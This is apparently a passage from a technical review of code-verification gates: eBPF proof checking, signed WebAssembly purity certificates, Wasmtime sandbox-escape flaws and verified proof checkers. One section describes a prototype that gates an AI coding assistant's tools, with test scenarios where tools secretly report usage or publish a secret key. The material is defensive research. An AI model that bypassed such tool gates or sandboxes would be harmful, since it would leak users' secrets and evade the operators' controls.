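Java does something similar with stack maps. Before running bytecode, the virtual machine checks that the code uses every value according to its type. Originally, it had to work out the types at points where several paths through the code meet, which could take repeated passes. Since version 6, Java compilers have been able to record those types in the compiled file, and the virtual machine checks them in a single pass. A false entry makes the check fail, so the virtual machine doesn't have to trust the compiler.

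*Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (Monniaux, 2024) describes the same division of labour inside compilers. An untrusted component, the oracle, finds an answer by any method, and a small verified checker checks it. Only the checker needs a correctness proof, which saves much work because such a proof can be much longer than the code it covers.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

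eBPF, a modern counterpart to the packet filters, lets users load small programs into the running Linux kernel. Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier checks the bytecode to ensure that the program is memory-safe and will terminate. The verifier doesn't require purity, since eBPF programs can call kernel functions that have side effects. But like a purity checker, it rejects some safe programs.

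*Prove It to the Kernel*, which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented at the 2025 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, proposes that the verifier request a proof when its own analysis can't show that a program is safe. Sun (2025) gives an example in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a set of proposed changes to Linux. A program's arithmetic leaves either 0 or −134 in a register. The program continues only if the value is negative, and then only if it equals −136. After both checks, it would read a register that hasn't been set, which the verifier forbids. No run can reach that read, but the verifier tracks only approximate ranges of values and can't rule out −136, so it rejects the program.

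With the proposed changes, the kernel handles the problem in five steps:

1. The verifier goes back over the path and records the exact expression for the register's value.
2. It writes a formula that is true only if this value can be both negative and equal to −136.
3. It sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which passes it to a solver called cvc5.
4. The solver finds that no value satisfies the formula and returns a proof, in this case 715 steps and 17,244 bytes long.
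5. The kernel checks each step, drops the impossible path and continues its analysis.

Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the proof checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules. In tests on 512 programs that the kernel had rejected, the new system accepted 403, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

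The 79% applies to one collection of 512 programs. Sun (2025) explained in a reply on the kernel mailing list that these programs remained after duplicates were removed from 1,588 compiled files, and that some share source code but were compiled differently. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), in a first response to the proposal, noted that many of the failures in the full set are similar. A collection with a different mix of failures could give a very different figure.

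The proposal also leaves the existing verifier in the trusted computing base. The proof checker helps the verifier accept more programs but does not address verifier bugs that let unsafe programs through. Sun and Su report in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that the verifier's complexity and frequent updates keep introducing such bugs.

In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) says the kernel still both finds and checks its own proofs, and proposes moving the search out of the kernel. A certificate would supply the invariants, and the kernel would only check them. An early prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, instead infer the invariants through types, while Wu, Feng and colleagues, in *VEP*, have programmers supply them through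 annotations. Fink considers the safety policy a central difficulty because the proof generator and the checker must use the same rules for every kernel function, and those functions keep changing.

### McCann's certificate, field by field

McCann's certifier records the results of the allowlist check in a short document, which McCann calls a purity proof, and then signs the module's hash together with a hash of that document. This is much less work than a theorem prover does.

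The table shows the certificate for McCann's example module, named `call`, which consists of 147 lines of Rust and compiles to 121 KB.

| Field | Content for `call` | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | `get_input_len`, `get_input`, `set_output`, `log` | Yes, through the record's hash |
| Classification | Data access for the two input functions, output for `set_output`, logging for `log`; all count as pure | Yes, through the record's hash |
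| Verdict | Pure | Yes, through the record's hash |
| Module hash | 32 bytes, computed with the standard hash function SHA-256 | Yes |
| Record hash | 32 bytes, also computed with SHA-256 | Yes |
| Signature | 64 bytes, made with the standard signature scheme Ed25519 | – |
| Metadata | Certifier's identity, time of signing, allowlist version and format version | No |

The certificate is 1,347 bytes, about 1% of the size of the module. The hashes and the signature take up 128 of those bytes. McCann counts the full record as part of the certificate when giving its size, but the formal definition includes only the record's hash and treats the record as a separate file. Either arrangement works if the consumer gets both the certificate and the record.

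Leaving the metadata unsigned is a mistake. Suppose the retailer accepts only certificates issued under version 5 or later of the allowlist. Anyone could take a certificate that lists version 3 and change the number to 5, and the signature would still verify. The damage is limited if the gate also compares the module's imports with the current allowlist, as McCann's does. But an auditor who has only the certificate can't rely on its date or version.

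McCann also writes that certificates include a hash of the allowlist's contents to prevent someone from reusing a version number for a different list. Neither the formal definition nor the pseudocode for building a certificate includes this hash. Adding it to the metadata and signing all the fields would solve both problems.

### Why the certificate can't move to altered code

McCann's certificate integrity theorem is that nobody can use a valid certificate for one module with a different module. Suppose a dishonest producer gets a certificate for a clean order-total module and wants to use it for a version that calls `send`. The producer has four options:

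- Attach the certificate unchanged. The gate then finds that the hashes don't match.
- Write the new module's hash into the certificate. The signature covers the old hash, so it no longer verifies.
- Prepare a clean module and a harmful one with the same hash before asking for the certificate. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.
- Sign the new hash. This requires the certifier's private key.

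The theorem therefore holds as long as SHA-256 and Ed25519 are secure. The certificate is also stricter about changes than proof-carrying code. If the producer recompiles the clean module and a single byte changes, the retailer needs a new certificate, even if the module does the same thing.

This argument doesn't depend on what the module imports. It would work equally well for a module that calls `send`, or for an image file. McCann's definition even allows the record's verdict to be "impure", and a certifier could sign such a record without breaking any rule of the signature scheme. The signature shows that the holder of a key approved these exact bytes, but not that the approval was justified.

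McCann overlooks this distinction in a later proof, which cites the integrity theorem to argue that a module with a valid certificate must be pure. That follows only if all the module's imports are on the allowlist and the allowlisted functions are pure. Elsewhere McCann acknowledges that the "proof" is more accurately an attestation. The record for `call` marks `log` as pure because the checker's list puts it in a pure category, but contains no evidence about what `log` does.

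The certificate gives a retailer who has the module little extra evidence of purity. In proof-carrying code, the producer may take seconds or days to find a proof that the consumer can check in milliseconds. McCann's modules don't require a proof that is hard to find, and the retailer can check the import list just as quickly without the certificate.

The certificate is more useful as a record of who approved what. McCann adds the certificate's hash to the log entry for each workflow step, along with hashes of the step's directives, the interpreter's checks, the result and the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, the hashes after it no longer match, so an auditor can tell months later which certificate applied to a step. The auditor can confirm the module's purity without its source code, as McCann says, but still needs the compiled module to compare its imports with the record.

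### Attestation records for other organisations

McCann also wants companies to rely on each other's checks. Suppose the retailer pays an accounting firm to total its orders on the firm's servers. The firm returns the total with an attestation record, which contains the purity certificate, the record of imports and a description of the firm's system. The description lists the name and version of the WebAssembly runtime, the allowlist version and the public keys of the certifiers the firm accepts. The firm's system signs hashes of all three parts with its key.

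To check the attestation record, the retailer confirms that the firm's key is on its list of trusted keys and verifies the firm's signature. It then verifies the purity certificate as the gate would and checks that the firm's system meets its requirements.

The retailer can't fully verify the certificate from what it has received. The gate computes the module's hash and reads its import list, but the attestation record doesn't contain the module. The retailer can confirm that a certifier signed a module hash and an import list together, but it has to trust the certifier's claim that the list belongs to that module.

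The retailer depends on the firm most of all. McCann claims that a successful check gives the retailer assurance without having to trust the module's author, the certifier or the firm's system individually, which is right about the author but wrong about the firm. A dishonest firm could total the orders with a module that also calls `send`, then return the genuine certificate of a clean module, and an honest certifier couldn't prevent this. But if a dishonest certifier signed a false import list, an honest firm would notice when its own gate read the module.

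McCann's acceptance rule also relies on trust. Each organisation keeps lists of the certifiers, runtimes and allowlists it accepts, and sets a minimum allowlist version. The rule requires the hash of the firm's allowlist, but the description of the firm's system includes only a version number, and two companies could use the same number for different lists. Even a matching hash would identify only the list, so the firm's version of `log` might still publish everything it receives.

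The attestation record also contains no hash of the input or the result, so it isn't tied to a particular run. McCann links the record to a run separately, by combining the record's hash with hashes of the retailer's run and the firm's run. The firm's run hash covers the input and the result, but the firm computes it, and McCann's definitions don't require the firm to sign it. McCann lists as a related open question whether the guarantees of two organisations still hold when one calls the other, given that the caller sees evidence of the other's checks only afterwards.

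*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by combining a proof with a cryptographic record. In this design, an AI system returns an answer with a proof that it follows from signed inputs under published rules. For example, the proof could show that a tax calculation follows the tax code. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time to a ledger whose entries nobody can change later. The proof concerns the answer itself, so it doesn't matter which program produced the answer.

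If the accounting firm's module is functionally pure, the retailer could get similar assurance about its total by requesting the module and rerunning it on the same orders. A matching total would confirm the firm's arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that the firm's servers hadn't leaked the order count.

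## What the gate checks again before execution

McCann's gate examines a module, its certificate and the record of its imports again before the module runs, because some problems arise or are discovered only after certification. Suppose a certifier approves the retailer's order-total module in March, and the retailer runs it in September. By then, someone may have replaced the file on the server, or the retailer may have removed a function from the allowlist after discovering that it leaks data. A faulty deployment script may also have paired the module with another module's certificate.

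### The six checks

The gate makes its checks in a fixed order and refuses the module at the first failure.

| Check | What the gate does | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Hashes the module and the record, then verifies the certifier's signature on the two hashes | Any module or record that the certifier did not sign, including an altered copy of one it did |
| 2. Module hash | Compares the module's hash with the one in the certificate | A certificate in which someone has edited the module hash |
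| 3. Record hash | Compares the record's hash with the one in the certificate | A certificate in which someone has edited the record hash |
| 4. Imports | Reads the import list from the module and compares it with the record | A record that leaves out an import, by mistake or on purpose |
| 5. Allowlist | Looks up every import in the current allowlist | A module that imports `send`, or a function that the retailer has removed since March |
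| 6. Verdict | Confirms that the record's verdict is "pure" | A record with the verdict "impure" |

If a producer swaps in the version with `send`, check 1 fails, because the gate computes the hashes from the files it has received. Checks 2 and 3 therefore don't catch any altered module that check 1 would miss. They are still useful for the log, which contains the certificate's hash. If the module hash in a certificate had been edited, an auditor who looked up that certificate would search for the wrong module.

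Check 6 also adds little, because once every import has passed check 5, the verdict should be "pure" by definition. Check 6 can reject only a record whose verdict contradicts its import list, or one made when the allowlist was shorter.

Purity therefore depends on checks 4 and 5. In McCann's formal definition, check 5 looks up the imports in the record, so it needs check 4 to confirm that the record matches the module. The pseudocode instead looks up the imports the gate has just read from the module, so its check 5 would stop `send` even without check 4.

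### What a thief could do with the signing key

Under the paper's own algorithm, the gate would reject the module with `send` even if a thief signed its record with the certifier's private key, though McCann writes that such a thief could sign any module as pure and get around the gate entirely. If the thief signs a truthful record, which lists `send`, the module passes the first four checks and fails the fifth. If the thief signs any record that doesn't match the module, such as one that omits `send`, the module fails the fourth.

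McCann comes closer to this conclusion by describing checks 4 to 6 as a second line of defence, but calls check 4 the critical one. Check 5 matters more, because a truthful record passes check 4. McCann also writes that the paper's definition of the trusted computing base includes the certifier, but it is not one of the five components in that definition. For purity alone, the definition is right to leave the certifier out.

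The signature limits which pure modules can run. A thief with the stolen key could approve a module that returns zero for every list, loops forever, or puts card numbers into the address of an HTTP directive. None of these needs a forbidden import, so a certifier who checked only imports and signed for anyone who asked would approve them too. The signature protects the retailer from such modules only if the certifier does something the gate cannot, such as testing the function, reading its source or confirming who wrote it.

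McCann's warning would be correct for a gate that stopped after check 3. Hornet, a Linux security module that verifies signatures on eBPF programs, is closer to that design. The Linux kernel documentation lists theft of the signing key among the threats Hornet does not address, but the eBPF verifier still examines the program itself as a second defence.

To protect the key, McCann recommends keeping it in dedicated hardware, replacing it on a schedule such as every quarter, and isolating the certifier from the network. A public log of certificates could also expose a theft afterwards. If the key is stolen, the retailer has to make the gate stop accepting it. McCann also suggests tying certificates to allowlist versions so that those made with a stolen key expire at the next update, but this would not work. A thief who still had the key could sign new certificates after the update, or change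 the version number on old ones, because the signature doesn't cover it.

### How long the checks take

McCann timed the gate on one Apple M-series computer, running each test 50 times after five warm-up runs. The times below are in microseconds.

| Module | Size | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `call` | 121 KB | 49 | 53 | 126 |
| `reason` | 133 KB | 53 | 68 | 199 |
| `poc`, a minimal test module | 22 KB | 11 | 15 | 56 |

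The paper's abstract and conclusion instead give 39 to 42 microseconds, and McCann does not explain the difference. The abstract also refers to four modules, but this table includes only `call` and `reason`. McCann gives no checking times for `code` or `memory`.

The discrepancy matters little in practice because the gate takes up only about 11% of the 447 microseconds of a first call to `call`.

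The argument for using this gate instead of the older check of Elixir imports is that Elixir code can cause effects without importing anything suspicious. Speed is not a reason to prefer it. McCann's comparison table gives the time for static analysis as "seconds", but McCann writes in the text that reading a loaded Elixir module's imports takes less than ten microseconds.

### Remembered verdicts

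To save time, McCann's gate stores each acceptance under the module's hash and skips the checks on later calls. It discards the stored results when the allowlist version changes or the certifier replaces its key.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. The paper advises scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of a check, and it requires the system to update remembered results whenever permissions change.

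The first of three weak points in McCann's version is the hash. McCann gives the time for later checks as zero, but hashing a 121 KB file takes some time, so exactly zero would mean that the gate reuses an earlier hash. If someone had replaced the file since then, the gate would still look up the old hash and find the stored acceptance.

Second, the gate stores the acceptance under the module's hash alone. If someone later presented the same module with an invalid certificate, the gate would not check the certificate. The module would still be the one the certifier approved, but the log would cite a certificate that nobody had verified.

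Third, the retailer may want to withdraw one module, perhaps because it turns out to skip refunds. Withdrawing it changes neither the allowlist nor the key, so the gate would keep accepting the module.

The simplest solution is to run all six checks every time. If a retailer used `call` separately for each of a million orders, the checks would add about 49 seconds to the more than six minutes that the calls themselves take. In most workflows the extra time would be too small to matter.

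### From checked bytes to running code

If the gate reads a module from disk and the runtime then opens the file again, an attacker has a brief chance in between to swap in code the gate hasn't checked. McCann's pseudocode avoids this by starting the module from the same bytes in memory that the gate checked.

The system that McCann measured also has to protect a compiled copy of the code. A processor can't execute WebAssembly directly, so the runtime first compiles it to machine code. Compiling takes about five milliseconds, so the system keeps the compiled code and reloads it for each call. The processor therefore runs the compiled copy rather than the WebAssembly that the gate checks.

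Wasmtime's documentation page *Struct Module* warns that the runtime only lightly validates compiled code when reloading it. Anyone who can alter the compiled copy can make the host run arbitrary code, so the program using Wasmtime must guarantee that the copy is exactly what the compiler produced. The documentation for Wasmex 0.14, the Elixir library that McCann used, repeats the warning and calls the loading function `unsafe_deserialize`.

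An attacker who could write to this cache could replace the code that computes the order total with machine code that sends the orders elsewhere. The WebAssembly file would be unchanged, so it would still pass all six checks. The import list wouldn't prevent this, because machine code outside the sandbox can call the operating system directly.

When Wasmtime loads compiled code straight from a file, it reads parts of the file only as it needs them, so a change made to the file after loading can still affect later runs. Wasmtime rejects compiled code from other versions of itself, which prevents an upgraded server from reusing an old copy by accident.

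McCann assigns the compiled code to a single process but does not discuss who else could write to it. A retailer could keep the code in memory that only the runtime can change. If the code has to be stored on disk, the runtime could keep a hash of it somewhere safe and check the code against that hash at each load.

Linux developers have been dealing with a similar gap in eBPF. An eBPF program often relies on maps, which are tables of data stored outside its instructions, and altering a table can change what a signed program does. Boscaccy (2026), *[PATCH v7 06/10] security* proposes a version of Hornet in which the kernel itself compares the tables with signed hashes, to stop anyone from changing them between the check and their use. Hornet does not protect against attacks after the program has loaded, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

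### Withdrawing approval

McCann uses allowlist versions to revoke certificates and specifies no revocation list. Each certificate records the allowlist version the certifier used, and the gate accepts only a limited range of versions. If the retailer changes the range from versions 1–3 to versions 2–4, every certificate issued under version 1 becomes invalid.

McCann's pseudocode for the gate contains no such check, and adding one would achieve little while anyone can edit the version number. The description is also inconsistent. McCann proves that a certificate remains valid when the allowlist only grows, but elsewhere requires the gate to compare the allowlist hash in the certificate with the current list's hash. Adding one harmless function would change the current hash and invalidate every existing certificate.

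The retailer may need to withdraw approval for several reasons, and versions are a poor way to handle most of them. If a function on the allowlist turns out to leak data, the retailer can remove it from the list, and every module that imports it will fail check 5. The retailer could also repair the function, because the host supplies it and the modules contain no copy.

If one module is pure but gives wrong totals, raising the minimum version would also disable every good module with an older certificate. A short list of forbidden module hashes would block only that module. If a key is stolen, the retailer has to remove the old public key from the gate and get new signatures for the modules it wants to keep. McCann acknowledges that urgent cases may need a dedicated revocation mechanism.

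### Paths around the gate

McCann's gate completeness theorem states that every workflow function that enters the system has a valid purity certificate, but the proof covers only WebAssembly modules. In the pseudocode that starts each step, the runtime checks the function's format, then sends WebAssembly through the gate but runs Elixir code directly, without a certificate.

The surrounding text describes three tiers: certified WebAssembly (Tier 1), Elixir code that has passed the older import check (Tier 2), and unchecked Elixir code for experiments (Tier 3). A company can set a minimum tier for each workflow, and McCann requires Tier 1 for third-party code. The pseudocode doesn't test the tier, though. If no minimum was in force and a stranger could label a submission as Elixir, the code would avoid all six checks. The log records the tier of each step, so an auditor could discover this,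 but only after the code had run.

A pure module could also pass impure code to the interpreter inside a directive. One of McCann's four modules, `code`, returns a directive for the interpreter to evaluate some code. The gate has checked the module but not that code, which is only data inside the directive. McCann says that functions in Python or JavaScript need their own compilation and certificate. The interpreter has to enforce this or confine the code in some other way.

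### Gates already in use

Java has had a gate since the 1990s. Its virtual machine type-checks bytecode when it loads a class. But as McCann notes, a class that passes this check can still open files and network connections through the standard library. A Java version of the retailer's function would pass even though it calls `send`.

The eBPF verifier examines behaviour more closely. According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, it first rejects programs that contain unreachable instructions. It then simulates the possible paths through the program and tracks what each register could hold. To save time, it skips a path if it has already accepted a case that covers the new one. This is safer than McCann's way of reusing a verdict, because the verifier first confirms that the verdict applies.

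eBPF programs can also call helpers, functions that the kernel supplies from a fixed list. The Linux manual pages' *bpf-helpers(7)* explains that each type of program may use only some of them. This resembles McCann's allowlist, but the helpers don't have to be pure. Some read the clock, write debugging messages or send a copy of a network packet to another device. Some can alter the packet that the program is examining. After a call to one of these, the verifier discards its earlier conclusions about pointers into the packet, and the program has to check its bounds again before reading more of it.

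Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called contracts, enforces a similar rule during execution. *EIP-214* (Buterin and Reitwiessner, 2017) proposed an instruction called `STATICCALL` that lets one contract call another without allowing it to change anything. The virtual machine sets a flag for the duration of the call. If the called contract tries to store data, create a contract, transfer money or write a log entry, the virtual machine raises an exception instead. The flag also applies to any contracts that the called contract calls, so it can't delegate the forbidden operation to them.

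The virtual machine reacts only to operations that a contract executes, so it avoids a type of false rejection that McCann's gate makes. A contract with a forbidden operation behind `if length(orders) < 0` would run normally because it would never reach that operation. The disadvantage is that the virtual machine detects a violation only partway through the call.

Buterin and Reitwiessner describe the result as a pure function that returns an output and does nothing else. But a contract can still read stored data that changes between calls, so the function isn't pure in the functional programming sense. Their rule on logging is stricter than McCann's because it treats a log entry as a change of state. The rule remains in use, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Test STATICCALL* lists dozens of test cases for a recent version of the network.

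### Gates for tools that have effects

Many programs are useful only because they have effects. An AI coding assistant, for instance, relies on tools, which are outside programs that write files or publish code when the model calls them. A gate therefore has to distinguish the effects the user wants from those the user doesn't, rather than refuse them all. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes a prototype that does this in three stages.

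Their main example has the same flaw as the retailer's function. A tool called `write_file` writes text to a file, as its description promises, but also sends the length of the text to a metrics service. In the first stage, static analysis of the tool's code produces a short summary of its possible effects, which they call a synopsis:

```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
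input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line shows that the tool may send information about the text over the network. But the analysis cannot determine which file the tool will write to, because the model chooses the path at run time. A gate with only this summary would have to allow writes to any file or forbid all writes.

In the second stage, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the rules for the current request. The rules might allow writing inside the project folder and forbid network access while the user is working on confidential code. The engine makes a new decision for each call, because an effect the user wants in one request can be harmful in another.

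The third stage happens inside the tool. The developer wraps each operation that has side effects in a sandbox, usually a thin layer around a library function. With each call, the policy engine sends the sandbox its limits, such as the folder it may write to, and the sandbox checks the actual path against them just before writing. The developer might forget a sandbox or tamper with its limits, so the static analysis also checks that every side effect goes through a sandbox and that nothing changes the limits before they reach it.

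Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on an existing set of developer tools written in Rust. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection, so that differences in the models' answers wouldn't affect the comparison. Each of the three scenarios had one variant in which the tools did what the user intended and one in which something went wrong:

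- **Key file:** The user asks the assistant to save an API key, a secret code for using an online service, in a file called `.env` in the project folder, and to add instructions to `.bashrc`, a settings file outside the project. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong folder and puts the key there.
- **Confidential code:** The user works on an open-source library and a proprietary application with the same tools. In the harmful variant, the tools secretly report usage to an outside server.
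- **Publishing:** The user has the assistant copy a `.env` file into a project and later publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key in the harmful variant and only a harmless debugging setting in the other.

| Protection | Key file: intended / harmful | Confidential code: intended / harmful | Publishing: intended / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed / **allowed** | Allowed / **allowed** | Allowed / **allowed** |
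| One sandbox around all the tools | **Blocked** / blocked | Allowed / **allowed** | Allowed / **allowed** |
| Static analysis alone | **Blocked** / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |

Bold type marks the wrong decisions. The single sandbox's fixed rules prohibited changes to `.bashrc` even when the user had asked for one. They also permitted network access, so the sandbox didn't stop the secret reporting or the publication of the key. Static analysis alone made one wrong decision, blocking the wanted files because it couldn't determine where the tool would write.

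The combined approach made all six decisions correctly. In the publishing scenario, static analysis alone forbade every shell command once a secret key was present. The combined approach could instead use the sandbox to hide the `.env` file and let the assistant publish the rest of the project.

Six hand-picked cases can show that the combination can make these distinctions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The prototype also relied on an assumed source that always supplied the right policy for each request. In practice, a user would have to write the rules or have another model generate them, and a wrong rule would produce a wrong decision however well the sandboxes worked.

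The design also needs evidence that the server runs the code that the analyser examined. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which program is running. This would serve the same purpose as the module hash in McCann's gate, where the consumer has the module and can compute the hash itself.

The network access rules are also coarse. The prototype can restrict a tool to certain domains, but reading a post on a social network and publishing one may involve the same domain. A refusal can also come too late. If an assistant writes a file, processes it and is then forbidden to take the next step, the first two effects have already happened. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping the calls that serve one request, so that either all their changes take effect or none do.

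## What must still be trusted

All the checks described so far run on software that may contain mistakes. The trusted computing base of a guarantee consists of every component whose failure could by itself make the guarantee false, so different guarantees can have different trusted computing bases. If the retailer wants to know only that the order-total module has no side effects, McCann's directive interpreter is outside the trusted computing base, because a faulty interpreter can't make the module impure. If the retailer also wants no message to leave without permission, the interpreter is inside it. The compiler that produced the WebAssembly file is outside in both cases, because the gate examines the compiler's output. The certifier is also outside in both cases, because someone who stole the signing key still couldn't get `send` past the gate.

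### What one fault would permit

| Approach | Trusted component | What a single fault would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Analyser | A function that calls `send` passes as pure |
| Inference | Descriptions of library methods | Every function that calls a wrongly described method can pass as pure |
| Scala | Compiler | A function's type omits a capability that the function holds |
| Scala | Capability library | Code does more with a file or connection than its type allows |
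| Scala | Runtime | Correctly typed code does something its type rules out |
| Scala | Modules assumed safe | Untrusted code gets secrets out through a module such as the cache |
| Scala | Local language model for classified text | Text from one request turns up in the answer to another |
| Proof-carrying code | Safety policy | A valid proof accompanies a program that does harm |
| Proof-carrying code | Proof checker, including the procedure that writes the formula | A forged or irrelevant proof gets an unsafe program accepted |
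| Certified purity | WebAssembly runtime | A module escapes and does anything the host program can do |
| Certified purity | Host functions | Every module that imports the faulty function gains its side effect |
| Certified purity | Allowlist | The gate accepts modules that import `send` |
| Certified purity | Gate | A module runs although its imports are forbidden |
| Certified purity | Directive interpreter | A request goes out without permission, although the module is pure |

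Odersky and colleagues list the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and the local model as trusted, and treat the cloud model that writes the code as a possible attacker. The modules assumed safe include most of the standard `scala` package. All four approaches also rely on an operating system, a processor and the compiler that built the checking software.

If an analyser's description of a library method is wrong, the retailer is exposed to whatever that method does. But a fault in the WebAssembly runtime can expose everything the host program can reach, which might include the password to the customer database.

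### From 17,000 lines to five components

McCann presents the short list of trusted components as a strength of the design. The new check requires the company to trust the five components in the table, whereas the older one required it to trust about 17,000 lines of workflow modules and any modules added later. McCann calls this a reduction from unbounded to bounded trust.

McCann is right that a future module, even one written by a stranger, adds nothing to the trusted computing base unless it needs a new host function. This is a strong argument for the design.

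The comparison with 17,000 lines is weaker, because it compares lines of code with components. One of the five components is Wasmtime, whose maintainers estimate in the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that each of its two main compilers took thousands of hours of engineering work. The 17,000 lines also remain in use for now, so the company has to trust both them and the new components.

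McCann's list leaves out some software that the guarantee depends on. The host functions run on Erlang's virtual machine, the Wasmex library connects that machine to Wasmtime, and a cache holds the compiled code. A fault in any of these could allow a side effect.

McCann proposes supplementing code review of the host functions with a ban on importing modules that perform input or output, enforced by static analysis. McCann rejects such analysis for workflow modules because a hostile author can hide effects from it. It suits host functions better because they are written by the company's own programmers, who are more likely to introduce an effect by mistake than to hide one deliberately.

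### Flaws in WebAssembly runtimes

Wasmtime confines a module partly through the machine code that its compiler produces. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* points out that this design assumes the compiler translates the module correctly. Fastly runs customers' modules on its servers, and in 2021 it found that Cranelift, now Wasmtime's default compiler, sometimes mistranslated modules by treating a large memory address as a negative number. A module could therefore reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its own memory.

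According to Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module*, a compiler flaw could have let a specially written module access another customer's sandbox or take control of the host program. Fastly audited the modules on its service, found none that exploited the flaw, and recompiled them all.

Such a flaw defeats McCann's gate. A malicious producer could submit a module that imports only `get_input_len`, `get_input` and `set_output`. The module would pass all six checks, because the gate examines the WebAssembly file and the error appears only in the machine code.

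Wasmtime's maintainers published 12 security advisories on 9 April 2026, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Less serious flaws let a module crash the host or read data from another running module. Further critical advisories followed in October and December.

| Date in 2026 | Kind of critical flaw | Systems at risk |
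|---|---|---|
| 9 April | The Winch compiler produces wrong memory accesses | Those that use Winch instead of the default compiler |
| 9 April | Cranelift produces wrong memory accesses | ARM64 processors, with 64-bit WebAssembly memories and a default protection turned off |
| 19 October | Cranelift cuts a number short | All processors, in older release lines |
| 19 October | Cranelift mishandles control flow, the order in which code runs | ARM64 processors |
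| 4 December | Cranelift miscalculates the distance of a jump | All release lines before the fixed versions |

The April flaws affected only certain configurations. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) notes that the first requires Winch, and JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that default settings protect users from the second. The October pair were harder to avoid. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that both scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, though the maintainers had reported no attacks. OffSeq classifies the first as a numeric truncation error (*CVE-2026-115889*, 2026) and the second as a control-flow error (*CVE-2026-115893*, 2026).

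OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) gives the December flaw a score of 9.8 and lists fixed versions for four release lines. A low-severity advisory from the same date describes a way for a module to stall the host without using up its allowance for host calls, which is another reason to combine fuel with a time limit.

McCann's tests probably ran on a runtime with one of these flaws. They used an Apple M-series computer, which has an ARM64 processor, and The Hacker News lists every Wasmtime release line available in April as vulnerable to the ARM64 flaw that the maintainers disclosed in October. McCann's theorem assumes a correct runtime, so the flaw doesn't refute it, but it does show that this assumption can fail for months before anyone notices.

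The maintainers found 11 of April's 12 Wasmtime flaws in a three-week search with AI tools, and some had been in the code for a long time, so the rise in advisories doesn't mean that Wasmtime has become less safe. But when a search stops finding flaws, that is only weak evidence that none remain. The April search found nothing new after its second week, yet both October flaws were already in versions in use.

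### Flaws in eBPF and its proof checker

The Linux kernel's eBPF system has a longer record. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects about 2,800 recorded flaws from 2016 to 2025 and sorts them by component. The three components that matter most for safety are the verifier, the compiler that translates accepted programs to machine code, and the runtime, which supplies the helper functions and tables.

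eBPF's runtime had more flaws than its verifier or its compiler, but the number of flaws isn't a good measure of danger. A flaw in the verifier can make it accept an unsafe program, and a flaw in the compiler can make a safe program unsafe after the verifier has approved it. The host functions in McCann's design do the same job as eBPF's helpers, so the eBPF record is a reason to review them as carefully as the gate.

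A small checker can also have many flaws. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in the 5,000-line proof checker that Sun and Su proposed for the kernel. Some rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the producer's conclusion without checking that it followed. Other bugs made the kernel access memory outside the intended range.

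Cai and colleagues showed that someone could use such bugs to forge a proof and get an unsafe program past a safety check. Appel and colleagues cited a crude rate of one security bug per 3,000 lines, which would have predicted one or two security bugs. Not all 13 bugs are security holes, but they show that even a short program needs a proof or a thorough audit.

### Proving the checker correct

Keel is also the name of the replacement that Cai and colleagues built. It reads the same certificates, and they proved its correctness with the proof assistant Lean in three stages:

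1. They wrote the checker as a pure function and proved that it accepts a certificate only if no values can satisfy the formula that describes a violation.
2. They wrote a second version in a small subset of C, and proved that it agrees with the first, never misuses memory and frees all the memory it allocates.
3. They proved that its running time and memory use grow no faster than in proportion to the size of its input, so a producer can't stall the kernel with a malicious certificate.

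Keel also separates the rewriting rules from the rest of the checker. A developer who adds a rule has to prove only that rule, and the existing proof still covers everything else.

On 1,891 test certificates, Keel, the checker with the proof, accepted every one that the old checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. It also rejected the forged certificates. In the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast overall as the old checker.

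Keel's trusted computing base still includes the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula to be proved, and the mathematical descriptions of C, computer arithmetic and the kernel functions that Keel calls. It also includes the program that prints the C code and the compiler that translates it. If the verifier writes a formula that leaves out a dangerous case, Keel will accept a valid proof of that formula even though the proof doesn't rule out that case.

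Verified compilers have similar limits. Monniaux describes CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages have a correctness proof, but a few stages at the beginning and end do not. Programmers also usually have to update a proof when they change the code it covers.

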